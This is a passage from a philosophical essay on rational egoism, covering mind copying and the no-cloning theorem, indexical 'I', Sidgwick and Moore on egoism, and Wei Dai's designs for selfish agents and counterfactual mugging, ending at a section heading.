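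If minds can't be copied, an egoist might not have to choose between duplicates. Practical difficulties wouldn't show that copying is impossible, because someone can always imagine a better scanner. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, argues that an obstacle that no future technology could overcome has to come from the laws of physics, and he thinks quantum mechanics is the only plausible source.

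The no-cloning theorem states that no procedure can take a system in an arbitrary, unknown quantum state and produce two systems in that state. A qubit, the simplest quantum system, can be in the state |0⟩, the state |1⟩, or a combination of the two, α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are its amplitudes. If you measure whether the qubit is 0 or 1, you get one answer and destroy the combination, so you can't read off α and β and prepare another qubit to match.

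A machine can't get round this by copying the qubit without looking. Suppose it copies |0⟩ correctly, giving |00⟩, and copies |1⟩ correctly, giving |11⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that the machine has to treat a combination as the same combination of the two cases. It therefore produces

α|00⟩ + β|11⟩.

Two separate copies of the original qubit would be in the state

(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) = α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩.

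These match only if the middle terms are zero, which requires αβ = 0. The machine therefore works only if the qubit was definitely 0 or definitely 1 to begin with.

The theorem doesn't stop anyone from copying a page of text, a file or an AI program on an ordinary computer, because these consist of definite symbols. It also doesn't prevent someone who knows how a state came about from repeating the procedure.

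Physicists can, however, move an unknown quantum state. In quantum teleportation, the sender and receiver share pairs of entangled particles in advance. The sender measures her system together with her half of the pairs and radios the results to the receiver, who uses them to recreate the state. The measurement destroys the original state. If being the traveller required having his exact quantum state, this would be the only way to send him to Mars, and Parfit's Branch-Line case could never happen. One person would leave Earth and one would arrive, as the egoist wants.

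### Whether minds depend on such states

We don't know whether anything that matters about a mind is in such a state. Aaronson asks whether the brain has a "clean digital abstraction layer", meaning a set of large-scale features that contain everything relevant to memory and thought, work like an ordinary digital computation, and are sensitive to quantum events only as a source of random noise with known probabilities. If it does, a machine could in principle copy that layer without harming the owner. If it doesn't, the machine would either miss something relevant to thought or have to do what the theorem forbids.

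Aaronson describes how it might turn out that minds cannot be copied. In his example, a single photon reaches the brain and slightly changes the paths of a few molecules near a sodium channel, one of the gates that determine whether a neuron fires. The channel opens, the neuron fires, other neurons follow, and the person takes a job in another city. He adds the much more speculative idea that some of these microscopic causes are "freebits", quantum states that nobody can predict, even probabilistically, because they go back to the beginning of the universe. He says he is sceptical of this picture, but he defends it as consistent with known physics and open to refutation. It would be refuted, for example, if the effects of a microscopic event in the brain took a year to reach a decision, or if they left other traces that a machine could measure.

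Aaronson sees the puzzles about duplicates as a reason to care whether minds can be copied, but not as evidence that copying is impossible. He warns against treating the puzzles as a reason to believe his picture, which an egoist might do.

Kent, who works on quantum foundations, is more cautious still. He writes that if Bob's consciousness or identity depends on his precise quantum state, the no-cloning theorem would rule out a replica of him. He doesn't say that either one does depend on that state. Elsewhere Kent allows that human identity could turn out to be uncopiable, possibly for this reason, and then assumes for the rest of the discussion that it can be copied.

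There is a good deal of evidence against the claim that minds cannot be copied. During some heart operations, surgeons cool the patient until the electrical activity of the brain stops, and patients usually wake up with their memories. This suggests that the brain stores memories in stable structures, such as the connections between neurons, which a fine enough scanner might record. Tegmark calculated in 2000 that a quantum superposition in a neuron would break down within about 10^(−13) seconds, while a neuron takes at least a thousandth of a second to fire. If he is right, brains can't do much delicate quantum computing. His calculation doesn't refute Aaronson, though, because a photon can determine whether a neuron fires without any superposition lasting that long.

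Aaronson thinks the most serious objection to his view involves a gerbil. A computer runs an AI program that can hold a conversation as well as a person. When it can't decide between two options, it uses the movements of a gerbil in a box across the room to break the tie. The gerbil may make the system impossible to predict, but we could replace it with another gerbil and the AI would be running the same program. If quantum noise plays the gerbil's role in the brain, a scanner that ignored it would miss nothing important. Aaronson replies that the noise in a brain may not be separable from the thinking as the gerbil is from the computer, which he regards as a question for neuroscience.

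Even if the egoist is right about the brain, his precise quantum state changes all the time, and he doesn't think he dies when it does. So having exactly the same state can't be necessary for being him. His view needs something else in the brain that no machine could copy, that stays the same through all these changes, and that he has reason to care about. Nobody has found such a thing. A man whose heart is failing could reasonably want a replica to finish his book and look after his children, even if it didn't have his exact quantum state.

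The no-cloning theorem also doesn't prevent an egoist from being divided or from having a duplicate. Surgeons who divide a brain don't copy any quantum state, because they give each recipient matter that was already there. The theorem prohibits a copying procedure, but two systems can still be in the same state by coincidence, so duplicates could exist elsewhere in a very large universe. At best, the theorem makes a nearby duplicate unlikely.

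### Wilkes on impossible cases

If duplication is impossible or nearly so, the egoist may doubt that he needs to answer questions about it. Kathleen Wilkes, a philosopher at Oxford, gave him some support in *Real People* (1988). She thought philosophers had drawn conclusions about persons from cases they hadn't described well enough to judge.

A useful thought experiment in physics changes one thing and leaves the rest of the world as it is. Wilkes asked what would stay the same if people split like amoebae. We would need to know how often they split, whether they can predict or prevent it, whether they marry, and how a university would be run if its members kept doubling. Our concept of a person developed in a world where people don't split, and Wilkes saw no reason to trust our verdicts about a world where so much else would differ.

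This is a serious criticism of anyone who tells a short story about splitting and reports what "we would say" about it. It has less effect on an argument that relies on logic, such as the argument that two people can't both be identical to one. Wilkes also thought that real life had its puzzles. Olson's survey lists her among those who doubt that cutting the connections between the hemispheres leaves two people in one body, but also among those who think that someone with multiple personality might literally be two or more thinking beings. An egoist who follows Wilkes can set the amoebae aside, but he may still have to consider people with multiple personality.

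Her criticism also concerns what we can learn from imaginary cases, whereas McFadzean is talking about cases that an agent believes might actually happen. He thinks it is incoherent to ignore those. An egoist could escape by being certain that nobody will ever duplicate him, but he isn't entitled to that certainty given what Aaronson and Kent leave open.

### A 1 per cent chance of a duplicate

A description can fit exactly one thing without being guaranteed to. "The candidate with the most votes" nearly always picks out one person, but two candidates sometimes tie, and British election law requires the returning officer to decide a tie by lot. Nobody thinks the possibility of a tie makes the rule that the candidate with the most votes wins incoherent, or makes ordinary winners illegitimate.

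An egoist can state his values in the same way. Suppose a clinic will scan Ann tonight. She is 99 per cent sure that minds can't be copied, in which case the scan will produce a useless file and one person will wake up tomorrow with her memories. She gives a 1 per cent chance to the scan working, in which case the clinic's machine will build a second person with her memories. Before she sleeps, she must choose between two trusts. The bed trust provides a good worth 10 only to whoever wakes up in her bed. The memory trust provides a good worth 9 to each person who wakes up remembering her life.

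Ann aims at the good of the one person who continues from her, if there is only one. If there are two, she falls back on the average of their goods. The bed trust is then worth

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 5 = 9.95,

and the memory trust is worth 9. She chooses the bed trust. The table compares her fallback rule with two others, and shows what happens if the chance of a duplicate rises to 15 per cent.

| Rule if there are two | Bed trust, 1% chance | Memory trust, 1% chance | Bed trust, 15% chance | Memory trust, 15% chance |
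|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average their good | 9.95 | 9.00 | 9.25 | 9.00 |
| Add their good | 10.00 | 9.09 | 10.00 | 10.35 |
| Count neither | 9.90 | 8.91 | 8.50 | 7.65 |

Ann should choose the bed trust on all three rules at 1 per cent, but at 15 per cent the rules give different results, because adding then favours the memory trust. Any one of the rules lets her rank her options consistently at either probability, so a small chance of a duplicate doesn't make her incoherent.

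McFadzean has a stronger case against an egoist with no fallback rule. If Ann has never decided what two successors are worth, the bed trust is worth 9.9 plus 1 per cent of an unknown amount. Strictly speaking, then, it has no expected value, and neither does nearly anything else she might do. But she may still know enough to choose. Suppose she is sure only that any reasonable rule would value two successors between 0 and 20. The bed trust is then worth at least 9.9, and the memory trust at most 8.91 + 0.2 = 9.11. If the chance of two successors is 15 per cent, the ranges overlap and she has to decide what two successors are worth, but until she does, her values are only incomplete, not contradictory.

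A better theory of the world can also unsettle preferences that have nothing to do with duplicates. In 1863, the French chemist Alexis Damour showed that the stones people called jade were two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A collector who wanted only jade then had to decide whether to keep buying both. His preference had been brittle in McFadzean's sense, since a better theory left it without a clear object, but he hadn't been contradicting himself by wanting jade before the discovery.

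Brittleness therefore doesn't imply incoherence. If it did, many impartial values would be incoherent too. When the clinic's machine works, a utilitarian who wants to maximise total happiness also has to decide whether two exactly similar streams of pleasure count once or twice.

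## Egoism that takes "I" as basic

An egoist who can't define himself by his causes, origin, location, hardware or brain could base his values on an indexical primitive, an "I" that he doesn't explain in terms of anything else. If somebody asks whose good he is after, he can say "mine", and if they ask which person that is, he can say "me". McFadzean thinks that most attempts to rescue egoism end up relying on this primitive and fail at that point. But every set of values has to start somewhere, and the egoist may reasonably ask why his can't start with "I".

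### Whether each person's good can be the only good

The complaint is much older than McFadzean's papers. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore claimed that egoism contradicts itself. People fail to notice, he wrote in the chapter called *Hedonism*, partly because they are confused about the phrase "my own good". Happiness can belong to Ann, but Moore thought its goodness can't. If it is good that Ann is happy, it is good absolutely, and Bob has as much reason to aim at it as she has. The argument then goes as follows:

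1. According to egoism, Ann's happiness ought to be her only ultimate aim.
2. That can be true only if Ann's happiness is the only thing that is good.
3. Egoism makes the same claim about Bob and his happiness.
4. So Ann's happiness and Bob's happiness are each the only thing that is good, which is impossible.

C. D. Broad, also at Cambridge, rejected the second step because it assumes what he called ethical neutralism, the view that everybody ultimately ought to aim at the same state of affairs. A neutralist can still give people different jobs. Ann may feed her children and Bob his, because children eat better that way, but both parents serve the same final aim. An egoist says that Ann and Bob have different final aims, so he doesn't have to say that either person's happiness is the only good thing.

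Broad compared egoism with an equally lopsided doctrine, on which each person ought to produce good experiences in everyone except himself. This doctrine isn't self-contradictory, but like egoism it conflicts with Sidgwick's principle that everyone's good is equally important. Broad pointed out that this conflict refutes either doctrine only if Sidgwick's principle is self-evident. Broad (1961) was still discussing egoism and neutralism in *G. E. Moore's latest published views on ethics*, nearly sixty years after Moore's book.

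Moore's "good absolutely" depends on the world alone, as McFadzean's valuations do, so his argument leaves out the centre in the same way.

### The point of view of the universe

Sidgwick held that the good of one individual is no more important than the good of another "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". He thought this principle supported utilitarianism when combined with a second, that a rational being ought to aim at good generally and not just at some part of it.

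In *Sidgwickian Ethics*, David Phillips imagines a rival view on which everyone has a reason to promote anybody's happiness, but each person ought to give their own three times the weight. Ann should then prefer a benefit of 4 for herself to a benefit of 10 for Bob, because hers counts as 12. She can still agree that 10 is more than 4 from the point of view of the universe. In *Utilitarianism and Egoism in Sidgwickian Ethics*, Shaver accepts that Sidgwick's principles don't exclude this view by themselves, though he thinks Sidgwick relied on other arguments to exclude it.

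Phillips and Shaver disagree about what an egoist should say to Sidgwick. Phillips thinks the egoist should deny that there is any universal good. Shaver finds this odd, because there must be something that people ought to want if they care equally about everyone. The egoist can admit that this good exists and say that he isn't interested in it. He declines to take the point of view of the universe, and the principle doesn't require him to.

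It is harder to say whether he has a good reason to decline. Phillips thinks Sidgwick's distinction between individuals supplies one. Ann feels her own toothache but not Bob's, so she has a special reason to want hers to stop. Shaver objects that this comes close to assuming the conclusion, since the question was whether people have a special reason to care about their own states. The argument also works only for goods that a person experiences. A mother may want her children to do well after her death, but she won't experience it.

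Phillips also uses a case from the philosopher Roger Crisp. You will get an extremely painful electric shock unless you go through one of two doors. If you choose the first, you will get a milder but still significant shock. If you choose the second, a stranger you can't see will get that shock and you will get none. Phillips thinks you plainly have a strong reason to choose the second door. Shaver doesn't share this intuition.

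He reads Sidgwick as making the weaker claim that nobody can prove to an egoist that the distinction between individuals is irrelevant to what he should ultimately aim at, or prove to a utilitarian that it is relevant. If that is right, an egoist who starts from "me" is in no worse a position than a utilitarian who starts from the universe, because neither can make the other accept his starting point.

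### What egoists can say to one another

Philosophers now usually state egoism in terms of agent-relative reasons, which can't be fully stated without referring to the person who has them. For example, Ann has a reason to want a medicine because it will cure *her*, and this doesn't give Bob a reason to want her to have it.

In *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability*, Pettit (2000) examines what follows when people generalise judgements based on such reasons. His subject is moral theories on which each person should, for example, keep their own promises even when breaking one would lead other people to keep more of theirs. He mentions egoists only for comparison, but the problem he raises applies to them too. If Ann ought to look after herself, so should anyone else in her situation, because her being Ann can't make the difference. Normally, if I judge that somebody ought to do something,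 I have a reason to prefer that they do it. Ann therefore has a reason to prefer that everyone look after themselves. Suppose ten of her neighbours will start looking after themselves only if she ruins her own health as a warning. Her principle now seems to require her to ruin it, since ten people would then look after themselves and only one wouldn't.

Pettit's way out is to attach an index to the word "right", so that it means "right for *a*" when *a* uses it. If *a* thinks that it is right for her to do O in circumstances C, she can generalise her judgement in either of these ways, where ∀*x* means "for every person *x*":

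(∀*x*)(it is rightₐ that *x* does O in C)

(∀*x*)(it is rightₓ that *x* does O in C)

If the index is always *a*, the egoist applies her own standard to everybody, and the problem with the neighbours comes back. If the index changes with the person, she accepts only that others may judge their own actions as she judges hers. "Prudent" works this way. Bob can agree that it is prudent for Ann to take the last seat on the train and still want it himself.

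Pettit thinks this has a substantial drawback. When Ann justifies herself to Bob, she can't appeal to anything they both value. She can only show him that he would have done the same in her place, as patriots of different countries can understand each other's loyalty without sharing it. Bob and Ann can still agree on what is right for each of them, so Pettit isn't saying that truth is relative. The drawback is greater for a rational egoist than the comparison with "prudent" suggests, because his "ought" already takes every kind of reason into account, and no further reason could settle who should get the seat. But a principle that fails to settle disputes needn't be incoherent.

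### Whether anyone needs "I" in order to act

When the shopper in Perry's story realised that *he* was making the mess, he stopped. Perry and Lewis persuaded many philosophers that agents can't do without such thoughts. If so, everyone would need "I", and the egoist might hope that this excuses him from explaining it.

In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever denied that indexicals have any special connection with action. Morgan (2023), in *Islands of Perspectival Thought*, explains their position with an example that uses two names for Venus, Hesperus and Phosphorus. Someone wants to send a missile to Hesperus and knows how to send one to Phosphorus, but does nothing because he doesn't know that they are the same planet. Neither name is an indexical. Perhaps the shopper made the same ordinary mistake of failing to connect two ways of thinking about one thing.

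Those who think "I" is special need the stronger claim that every intentional action depends on a thought about oneself as "I". (Nobody would say the same of thoughts about Hesperus.) The philosopher Ofra Magidor proposed a counterexample. Suppose she intends that Oxfam receive a donation, and reaches into her pocket for a banknote. She has to move her shoulder blade, but she doesn't form an intention to move it, because her nervous system handles that. If it handled the other steps too, she could act on her original intention without thinking about herself at all.

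Morgan thinks the example works, but that no similar example would work for "now". An explanation of Ofra's action has to show why she gave money when other people didn't. It is enough to say that the intention was hers, because one person's intention can't issue in another person's action. Morgan tests this with a case in which he operates your body by remote control while you are unconscious and uses it to shoot the President. The killing is Morgan's act, not yours, even though it may look as if you are acting.

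The explanation also has to account for why someone acts when they do. Morgan imagines doing his physiotherapy exercises at 12.03. Having the intention at 12.03 doesn't explain why he started then, because he may have had it since breakfast. An intention to do them at some time or other doesn't explain it either. Even if he intended to do them at 12.03, he would not have started unless he realised that it was 12.03 *now*. A person exists at many times and so has to choose when to act, but nobody has to choose which person to act as.

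Peter Ludlow, who thinks action requires both words, objects to a similar example from Cappelen and Dever, in which a man called Herman saves a child called Nora while thinking only about her. Ludlow asks why Herman cares about Nora when there are billions of children. The natural explanation, he says, is that she is *his* daughter. That may be true of Herman, but a passer-by with no children could also pull Nora out of danger, so the objection doesn't show that every rescue depends on a thought about oneself.

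Ismael and Pollock, in *So You Think You Exist?*, treat this as an engineering question. A program that plays chess by reasoning about its moves can aim at a win for black without having any way to refer to itself. A robot that looks after itself could perhaps use a description, such as "the first type 17 robot constructed", if its designers could be sure the description would always fit. They can't be sure of that in an unpredictable environment, so a robot with wide-ranging personal goals needs a symbol for itself that doesn't work by description. Ismael and Pollock think that even a robot with no personal goals would need one, because it has to learn from experience what *it* can do. This is compatible with Morgan's conclusion, since Ofra may be able to make one donation without "I" but would need it to work out how much she can afford next month.

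If Perry's defenders are right that every action requires "I", then generous people need the word as much as egoists do, as in the generous version of Lewis's two gods. So the fact that people need "I" to act can't show that they have special value, or that they should act for their own benefit.

If Cappelen and Dever are right, an egoist can't defend his use of "I" by saying that every agent has to use it, though it doesn't follow that he is wrong to use it. A generous person like Ofra can leave herself out of her intention because she isn't part of what she wants. Morgan points out that if she wanted *Ofra* to donate, but didn't know that she was Ofra, we couldn't explain why that desire should lead her to act. An egoist is always part of what he wants, so he needs "I" even if other people can do without it.

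Needing to think "now" in order to act doesn't make present goods more important than future ones. A thirty-year-old egoist has to think "Now is the time to sign" when he joins a pension scheme, but he signs to benefit himself at seventy. So Morgan's conclusion that only "now" is essential doesn't show that the egoist has chosen the wrong indexical, though it seems to help Parfit, who asked why an egoist gives special importance to "I" but not to "now".

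### Why care about this person?

The participant in the drug trial who learned that *she* had taken the dangerous drug felt something different from pity. Setiya thinks the mere fact that she is the one who took it gives her no rational basis for this reaction. As Guillot and O'Brien reconstruct it, his argument starts from the claim that people can think of themselves as "I" because each of us knows one person in a special way. For example, I can know what I believe or where my legs are without inferring it or asking anybody.

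Setiya then appeals to a principle he calls Harmony. If some relation to a thing lets us think about it in a certain way, that relation should also make sense of how we respond to those thoughts. For example, I can think of a place as "here" because I am there, which also explains why it makes sense to reach out when I think "My glass is here." But knowing somebody first-hand doesn't explain why I should care especially about her. Setiya concludes that I have reason to care about myself because I am a human being, which is equally a reason to care about anyone else.

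Guillot and O'Brien accept a version of Harmony but think that Setiya has left something out. They say that I have a special way of acting as well as a special way of knowing about myself. If I directly change something by acting, I change myself. Setiya answers that this would only give me a reason to look after myself as a tool. They reply with the example of a woman who has one paralysed hand. If she picked it up with her other hand and used it to press the keys of a keyboard, the paralysed hand would be her tool. When she types normally with her good hand, she isn't using a tool in that way, and she doesn't have to decide whether to act with herself or with something else.

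On their view, an agent is the source of her ends as well as the one who pursues them, and she can't value anything without also valuing herself as the one who values it. Similarly, an Olympic champion can't treasure her gold medal if she thinks the judges were incompetent. But she can trust the judges without caring whether they are happy, so the comparison supports respect for one's own judgement more clearly than concern for one's own welfare.

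Guillot and O'Brien don't claim that their argument alone gives anyone a reason to pursue their own well-being or put themselves first. They follow the British philosopher Richard Wollheim, who held that my future matters to me in a different way from yours, which doesn't mean that it matters more. If I insure my own house against fire and not my neighbour's, it doesn't follow that I would rather his house burned down than mine. This is a plausible account of self-concern, but an egoist needs to rank people's interests, and a reason that doesn't compare people can't justify a ranking.

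Their argument also starts from the person who is acting now. They suggest that she will care about the future as well, because she can predict that future events will one day be happening "now". But the traveller can predict this about events in both booths on Mars. He can't directly move either man's arm, so he isn't acting as either of them.

Setiya appeals instead to self-love. He thinks it is permissible to love any human being, whatever they are like, and to be disproportionately concerned about them as a result, so one may love oneself. Guillot and O'Brien object that even a participant who hated himself would react differently on learning that he had taken the drug. A rational egoist should be dissatisfied too, because he thinks Ann *ought* to favour Ann, whereas Setiya's theory would also allow her to devote herself to Bob.

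Moran (2025), in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, doubts that "love" is the right word for an egoist's attitude to himself. In the film *Groundhog Day*, a woman tells the self-centred Phil that he will never love anyone but himself, and he answers that he doesn't even like himself. Phil is selfish because other people don't matter to him in the right way, rather than because he is fond of one particular person. Self-love also differs from love for another person in that nobody can wonder whether it will be returned.

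Moran thinks Setiya's question, "Why care so much about that person?", comes from looking at oneself from the outside. He borrows an example from the philosopher Kristina Musholt, in which a squirrel sees walnuts on a nearby branch and jumps. The squirrel has to represent the branch and the nuts, but it needn't think that one particular squirrel is hungry and deserves special treatment. People are often like this too, because having a desire doesn't make it a desire about oneself. A man who wants to learn the clarinet, for example, isn't usually trying to add a certain person to the world's clarinettists.

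Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, drew a stronger conclusion from this distinction. If a person's happiness consists in getting what he wants, he must want some things besides his own happiness, such as food, music or the success of a friend. Otherwise, Butler argued, self-love would have nothing to pursue except the avoidance of pain. An egoist can accept this and still judge all these pursuits by how much they contribute to his life. But then he is looking at himself from the outside, which Moran thinks is the source of the problem.

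Moran's account works well for hunger, but the squirrel doesn't have to decide which squirrel gets the walnuts. The traveller at the ticket desk can give the hotel room to only one of two men, so he has to ask why one of them in particular should have it. Setiya himself says that people in pain have a reason to change their condition that doesn't depend on any belief about who is suffering. He is asking about beliefs such as "I will suffer." Moran replies that if Setiya separates this belief from the ordinary anticipation of pain, it is no longer something ordinary people think. But an egoist who joins a pension scheme isn't moved by present hunger or pain. He relies on the belief that the pensioner will be him, and if someone asks why that matters, he can only repeat the belief.

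### Making "I" part of the world

Some philosophers have tried to give the egoist a further argument by treating the difference between "me" and everyone else as a feature of reality. In *On Myself, and Other, Less Important Subjects* (2009), Caspar Hare proposed that only one person's experiences are *present*. If Hare and somebody else both burn their hands, both are in pain, but only Hare's pain is present. He thinks experiences simply have this property or lack it, rather than being present to a particular person, much as some philosophers of time think one moment is simply the present one and not just the moment at which someone is speaking.

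This would let an egoist answer Moore on Moore's own terms. A world with less *present* pain could be better absolutely, so when Hare prefers relief for himself, he prefers the better world. Guillot and O'Brien deny that "me-ness" is a property that adds to a person's goodness, and cite Hare as someone who disagrees.

The main difficulty is that Bob can make the same claim about his own experiences, on equally good grounds. If only Hare's experiences are present, Bob is wrong, although he could never find this out. Hare answers that Bob's experiences are the ones present from Bob's point of view. But if presence depends on the point of view, "present" begins to look like another word for "mine", and presence no longer makes Hare's relief better absolutely.

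The property would also be of little use to the traveller. There might be a fact about which of the two men on Mars will have the present experiences, but both men would say "I do," and there is no test that he could carry out to tell which to believe. He still wouldn't know which booth to book the hotel room for.

Benj Hellie reached a similar idea from the philosophy of consciousness. A complete list of conscious subjects and their experiences would include an entry for Hellie. In *Against Egalitarianism* (2013), he asked why, of all these subjects, that one is the one whose experiences are "live". He called this the vertiginous question. The answer can't be found in the list, because every subject is described in the same way, and he took this to be a problem for theories on which all streams of consciousness are on a par.

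A critic can reply that the question has a trivial answer. Anyone who asks it is asking about their own experiences, so of course those are the live ones. Someone might just as well ask at noon why, of all times, it is noon *now*. Many people feel that this reply misses something, but what it misses may be only what Lewis's two gods lacked, and Lewis explained that without adding any facts to the world. Even if Hellie is right that there is something more, an egoist would still have to argue that it makes his own toothache worse than Bob's.

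### A word for nobody, or for everyone

Ismael and Pollock take the opposite view. To connect what it sees, wants and can do, their robot needs a symbol for itself, but the engineers don't have to install anything for the symbol to stand for. They compare the symbol to the pointer on the screen of a satellite navigation device. The driver will get home whether we say the pointer stands for itself, the device or the device's location.

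Ismael and Pollock argue that the symbol doesn't stand for the robot's body, although it seems obvious that it does. They imagine a creature with eyes on long stalks, whose point of view is three feet in front of its head. It would naturally believe that it was located there, in empty air, so its "I" can't stand for anything physical. But nobody who built such a creature would have put a non-physical self into it, so its "I" stands for nothing. Human thought works in much the same way, so perhaps our "I" stands for nothing too. Ismael and Pollock call the view that there are no selves *nolipsism*. If it is true, an egoist has been pursuing the good of nobody, although his plans would work as well as before.

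Ismael and Pollock don't endorse nolipsism. They think the argument for it is strong, but they also think nobody can rationally believe "I do not exist." They admit they don't know what to conclude.

The argument also has a gap. They say that the creature can't give up its belief about where it is, because it would also have to give up beliefs such as "There is an apple in front of me." But elsewhere they point out that perception only has to locate things in relation to *here*. The creature could still believe that there is an apple in front of here, and accept that it is an animal whose head is three feet further back. Its "I" can then stand for the animal, as most people would assume. Their account of what "I" does survives this objection. It explains why an egoist can't replace the word with a description, without making him special.

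Arnold Zuboff argues in *One Self* (1990) and elsewhere that all experience is equally mine. He says a pain is mine because of its immediacy, the way it hurts here and now. Every pain is immediate in this way, whoever has it, so he concludes that every pain is mine. On his view, I seem to be only one person because the experiences in one brain don't include memories of the experiences in another.

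Zuboff supports this with an argument about probability. Suppose a hotel contains an enormous number of sleeping guests, and the manager will wake either all of them or just one, chosen at random. If you find yourself awake, you have good evidence that he woke everybody, because otherwise you would almost certainly still be asleep. On the usual view of what I am, I wouldn't have existed if a different sperm had reached the egg, and the same is true of each of my ancestors. My existence would then be as unlikely as being the only guest to wake. On Zuboff's view, I exist whenever anyone does, so he thinks my existence is evidence that he is right.

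The two cases differ, however, because the guests already existed and each could have slept on, whereas no possible people were waiting to be picked. If another sperm had reached the egg, somebody else might now be amazed at his luck in existing. The argument from immediacy has a similar weakness. Every place is "here" to the people in it, but London and Paris are still two places. Likewise, every pain can be immediate to the person who has it without all pains belonging to one person.

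If Zuboff were right, the traveller could stop worrying about the booths, because he would be the man in each of them. Moore's contradiction would also disappear, since Ann's good and Bob's good would be the same person's good. But the traveller would also be the attendant who straps him into the machine, so if the attendant had the worse toothache, a consistent egoist would have it treated before his own.

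## What an egoist would choose before being copied

An egoist who refuses to explain "me" may still have trouble making plans that depend on it. Wei Dai describes this problem in the post *Where do selfish values come from?* and in the discussion below it. Suppose a clinic is about to copy Ann. It will then offer one of the two resulting people a choice between 1 unit of pleasure for herself and 2 units for the other. Ann expects to continue as both, so she hopes the chooser will give the 2 units to the other. But if the chooser is still an egoist, she will keep the 1 unit. Ann can predict this, so if she could change her values before the copying, she would stop being an egoist.

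Nobody exchanges names in this case, so the replies to McFadzean's theorem don't help Ann. She states her value with a pronoun, as "my good", and each copy inherits it word for word. Dai objects that this value isn't reflectively stable, because Ann, judging by that same value, would choose to replace it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies more generally when agents keep their properties over time.

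Before copying, egoists could claim stable preferences as an advantage. Proximus, who cares less about pains that are further in the future, puts off the dentist and later wishes he hadn't. A rational egoist cares equally about every time in her life, so she makes the same judgment about her pension at thirty and at seventy. She loses this stability when somebody copies her.

### How much Ann has to care about the other copy

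Dai's case works only if Ann cares beforehand about the copy who doesn't get to choose. Suppose she gives the chooser's good a weight of *q* and the other copy's good 1 − *q*. Keeping the 1 unit is then worth *q* to her, and giving the other copy 2 units is worth 2(1 − *q*). She prefers giving whenever *q* is less than 2/3, so she can somewhat favour the chooser and still disagree with her.

Ann wants the chooser to give even if she thinks she will continue as only one of the copies. If she believes there is a further fact about which copy she will be, and thinks each equally likely, her expected value is 1/2 if the chooser keeps and 1 if the chooser gives.

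Ann could avoid this problem by caring only about the original, as long as the clinic offers the choice to the original. If it offers the choice to the new copy, Ann will want the copy to give the original the 2 units, but the copy will want to keep the 1 unit for herself. Ann could instead believe that copying ends her life, but then she has no selfish reason to provide for either copy. Anyone who thinks the traveller has a selfish interest in what happens in both booths on Mars has already accepted the premise Dai relies on.

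### Three designs for a selfish agent

Dai asks how a designer could make an agent selfish in the first place, and finds three possibilities in existing theories of AI:

- A *perception agent* values what comes in through its own senses. The example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run, which tries to maximise the reward it receives.
- A *description agent* values what happens in the world, and its designer has written a detailed description of the agent into its values. The description never changes.
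- A *narrowing agent* starts by caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

The perception agent most resembles ordinary people. One commenter said selfishness was hardly a mystery, because you are connected only to your own nervous system and feel only your own pleasures and pains. Dai replied that this was the first of his three explanations, and that it led to the problem with copying.

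The narrowing agent is stranger, but it explains why Ann changes her mind. Before the clinic copies her, she has a single history of observations that both copies will share, so she cares about both. After the copying, one copy sees a screen that reads "You will choose". The other hasn't seen it, so the chooser stops caring about her.

Dai thinks the description agent is stable, but he doesn't think people can be born that way, because a newborn's brain contains no detailed description of the person it belongs to. A commenter suggested that a person might need only a pointer, not a description, to refer to himself. A computer can find data by storing a number for its position in a file. If you move that number to a computer with different files, it leads to different data, but if you move the whole computer, it still leads to the same data.

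This is a good account of how "me" could work in a brain, but it doesn't help Ann. If somebody copies the computer, the number on each machine will lead to that machine's own data. A pointer is the pronoun form in hardware, so each copy of Ann will use it to find herself.

### A coin that has already landed

Dai calls the perception agent and the narrowing agent unstable mainly because of a problem from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, which involves no copying. Omega, an imaginary being who predicts people perfectly, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks you for $100. It says that if the coin had come up heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails.

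Someone who knew about the game before the toss would want to be a person who pays, because such a person can expect

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950,

while a person who refuses can expect nothing. But you hear about it only after the coin has landed. Paying now costs $100 and brings you no benefit in the world you are actually in. You could have hired somebody to fine you $1,000 for refusing, but Nesov rules this out because you didn't know that you would need to.

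The perception agent refuses, because after tails it assigns zero probability to receiving the $10,000. The narrowing agent also refuses. The person who would have received the money would have seen heads, and the agent stopped caring about that person when it saw tails. Before the toss, both agents would have preferred to be agents who pay.

This is weaker evidence against egoism than the copying case. Suppose Omega makes the same offer to the director of a famine charity, who has no interest in her own welfare. After tails, she could use the $100 to feed people, and Omega won't pay her the $10,000. If she considers only the world she is in, she will refuse too. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports that causal and evidential decision theory, the two best-known theories of rational choice, both recommend refusing, whatever the money is for. Dai's updateless decision theory recommends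 paying, because under it an agent follows the plan that would have looked best before the agent learned anything.

The director can adopt that theory and still aim only at feeding people. When the clinic asks a generous copy of Ann to choose, she gives away the 2 units for the same reason Ann would have wanted her to. The egoist copy can agree with Ann about this only if she cares less about herself.

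### Freezing or rewinding

Suppose a narrowing agent cares about a hundred people today and expects to care about only ten of them tomorrow. By its present values, the other ninety will then lose out, so it should stop the narrowing today and turn itself into a description agent that cares about the same hundred for good. Dai thinks an AI with this design would freeze its values in this way.

Dai thinks a human might reason differently. Besides judging their values by those same values, people can ask whether they acquired them for a good reason. Someone might conclude that it was a mistake to stop caring about other people just because those people had seen different things from her. She would then want to rewind her values. If she rewound them to the time before her first observation, she would care about everyone and no longer be selfish. Dai also mentions a third possibility, that people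 might keep their unstable way of deciding because they don't want to become too alien. He doesn't choose between the three.

An egoist about to be copied has a reason to freeze her values that doesn't apply to rewinding them. Ann wants her copies to look after each other, and they will if she freezes her values just before the copying. If she instead rewinds her values to infancy, the copies will spend much of their effort on strangers, which she doesn't want. To choose rewinding, she would need to believe that learning who one is should never change what one cares about, which is the premise that value attaches only to uncentred worlds. An egoist who rejected that premise in McFadzean's theorem can reject it here too.

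But values frozen at the moment of copying cover both copies, while values frozen an hour later cover only one. The chooser, who has read the screen, would freeze hers to cover only herself. Stability requires each of them to stop narrowing her values at once, but it doesn't determine which of them stopped at the right time.

### What a selfish copy would pay for a ticket

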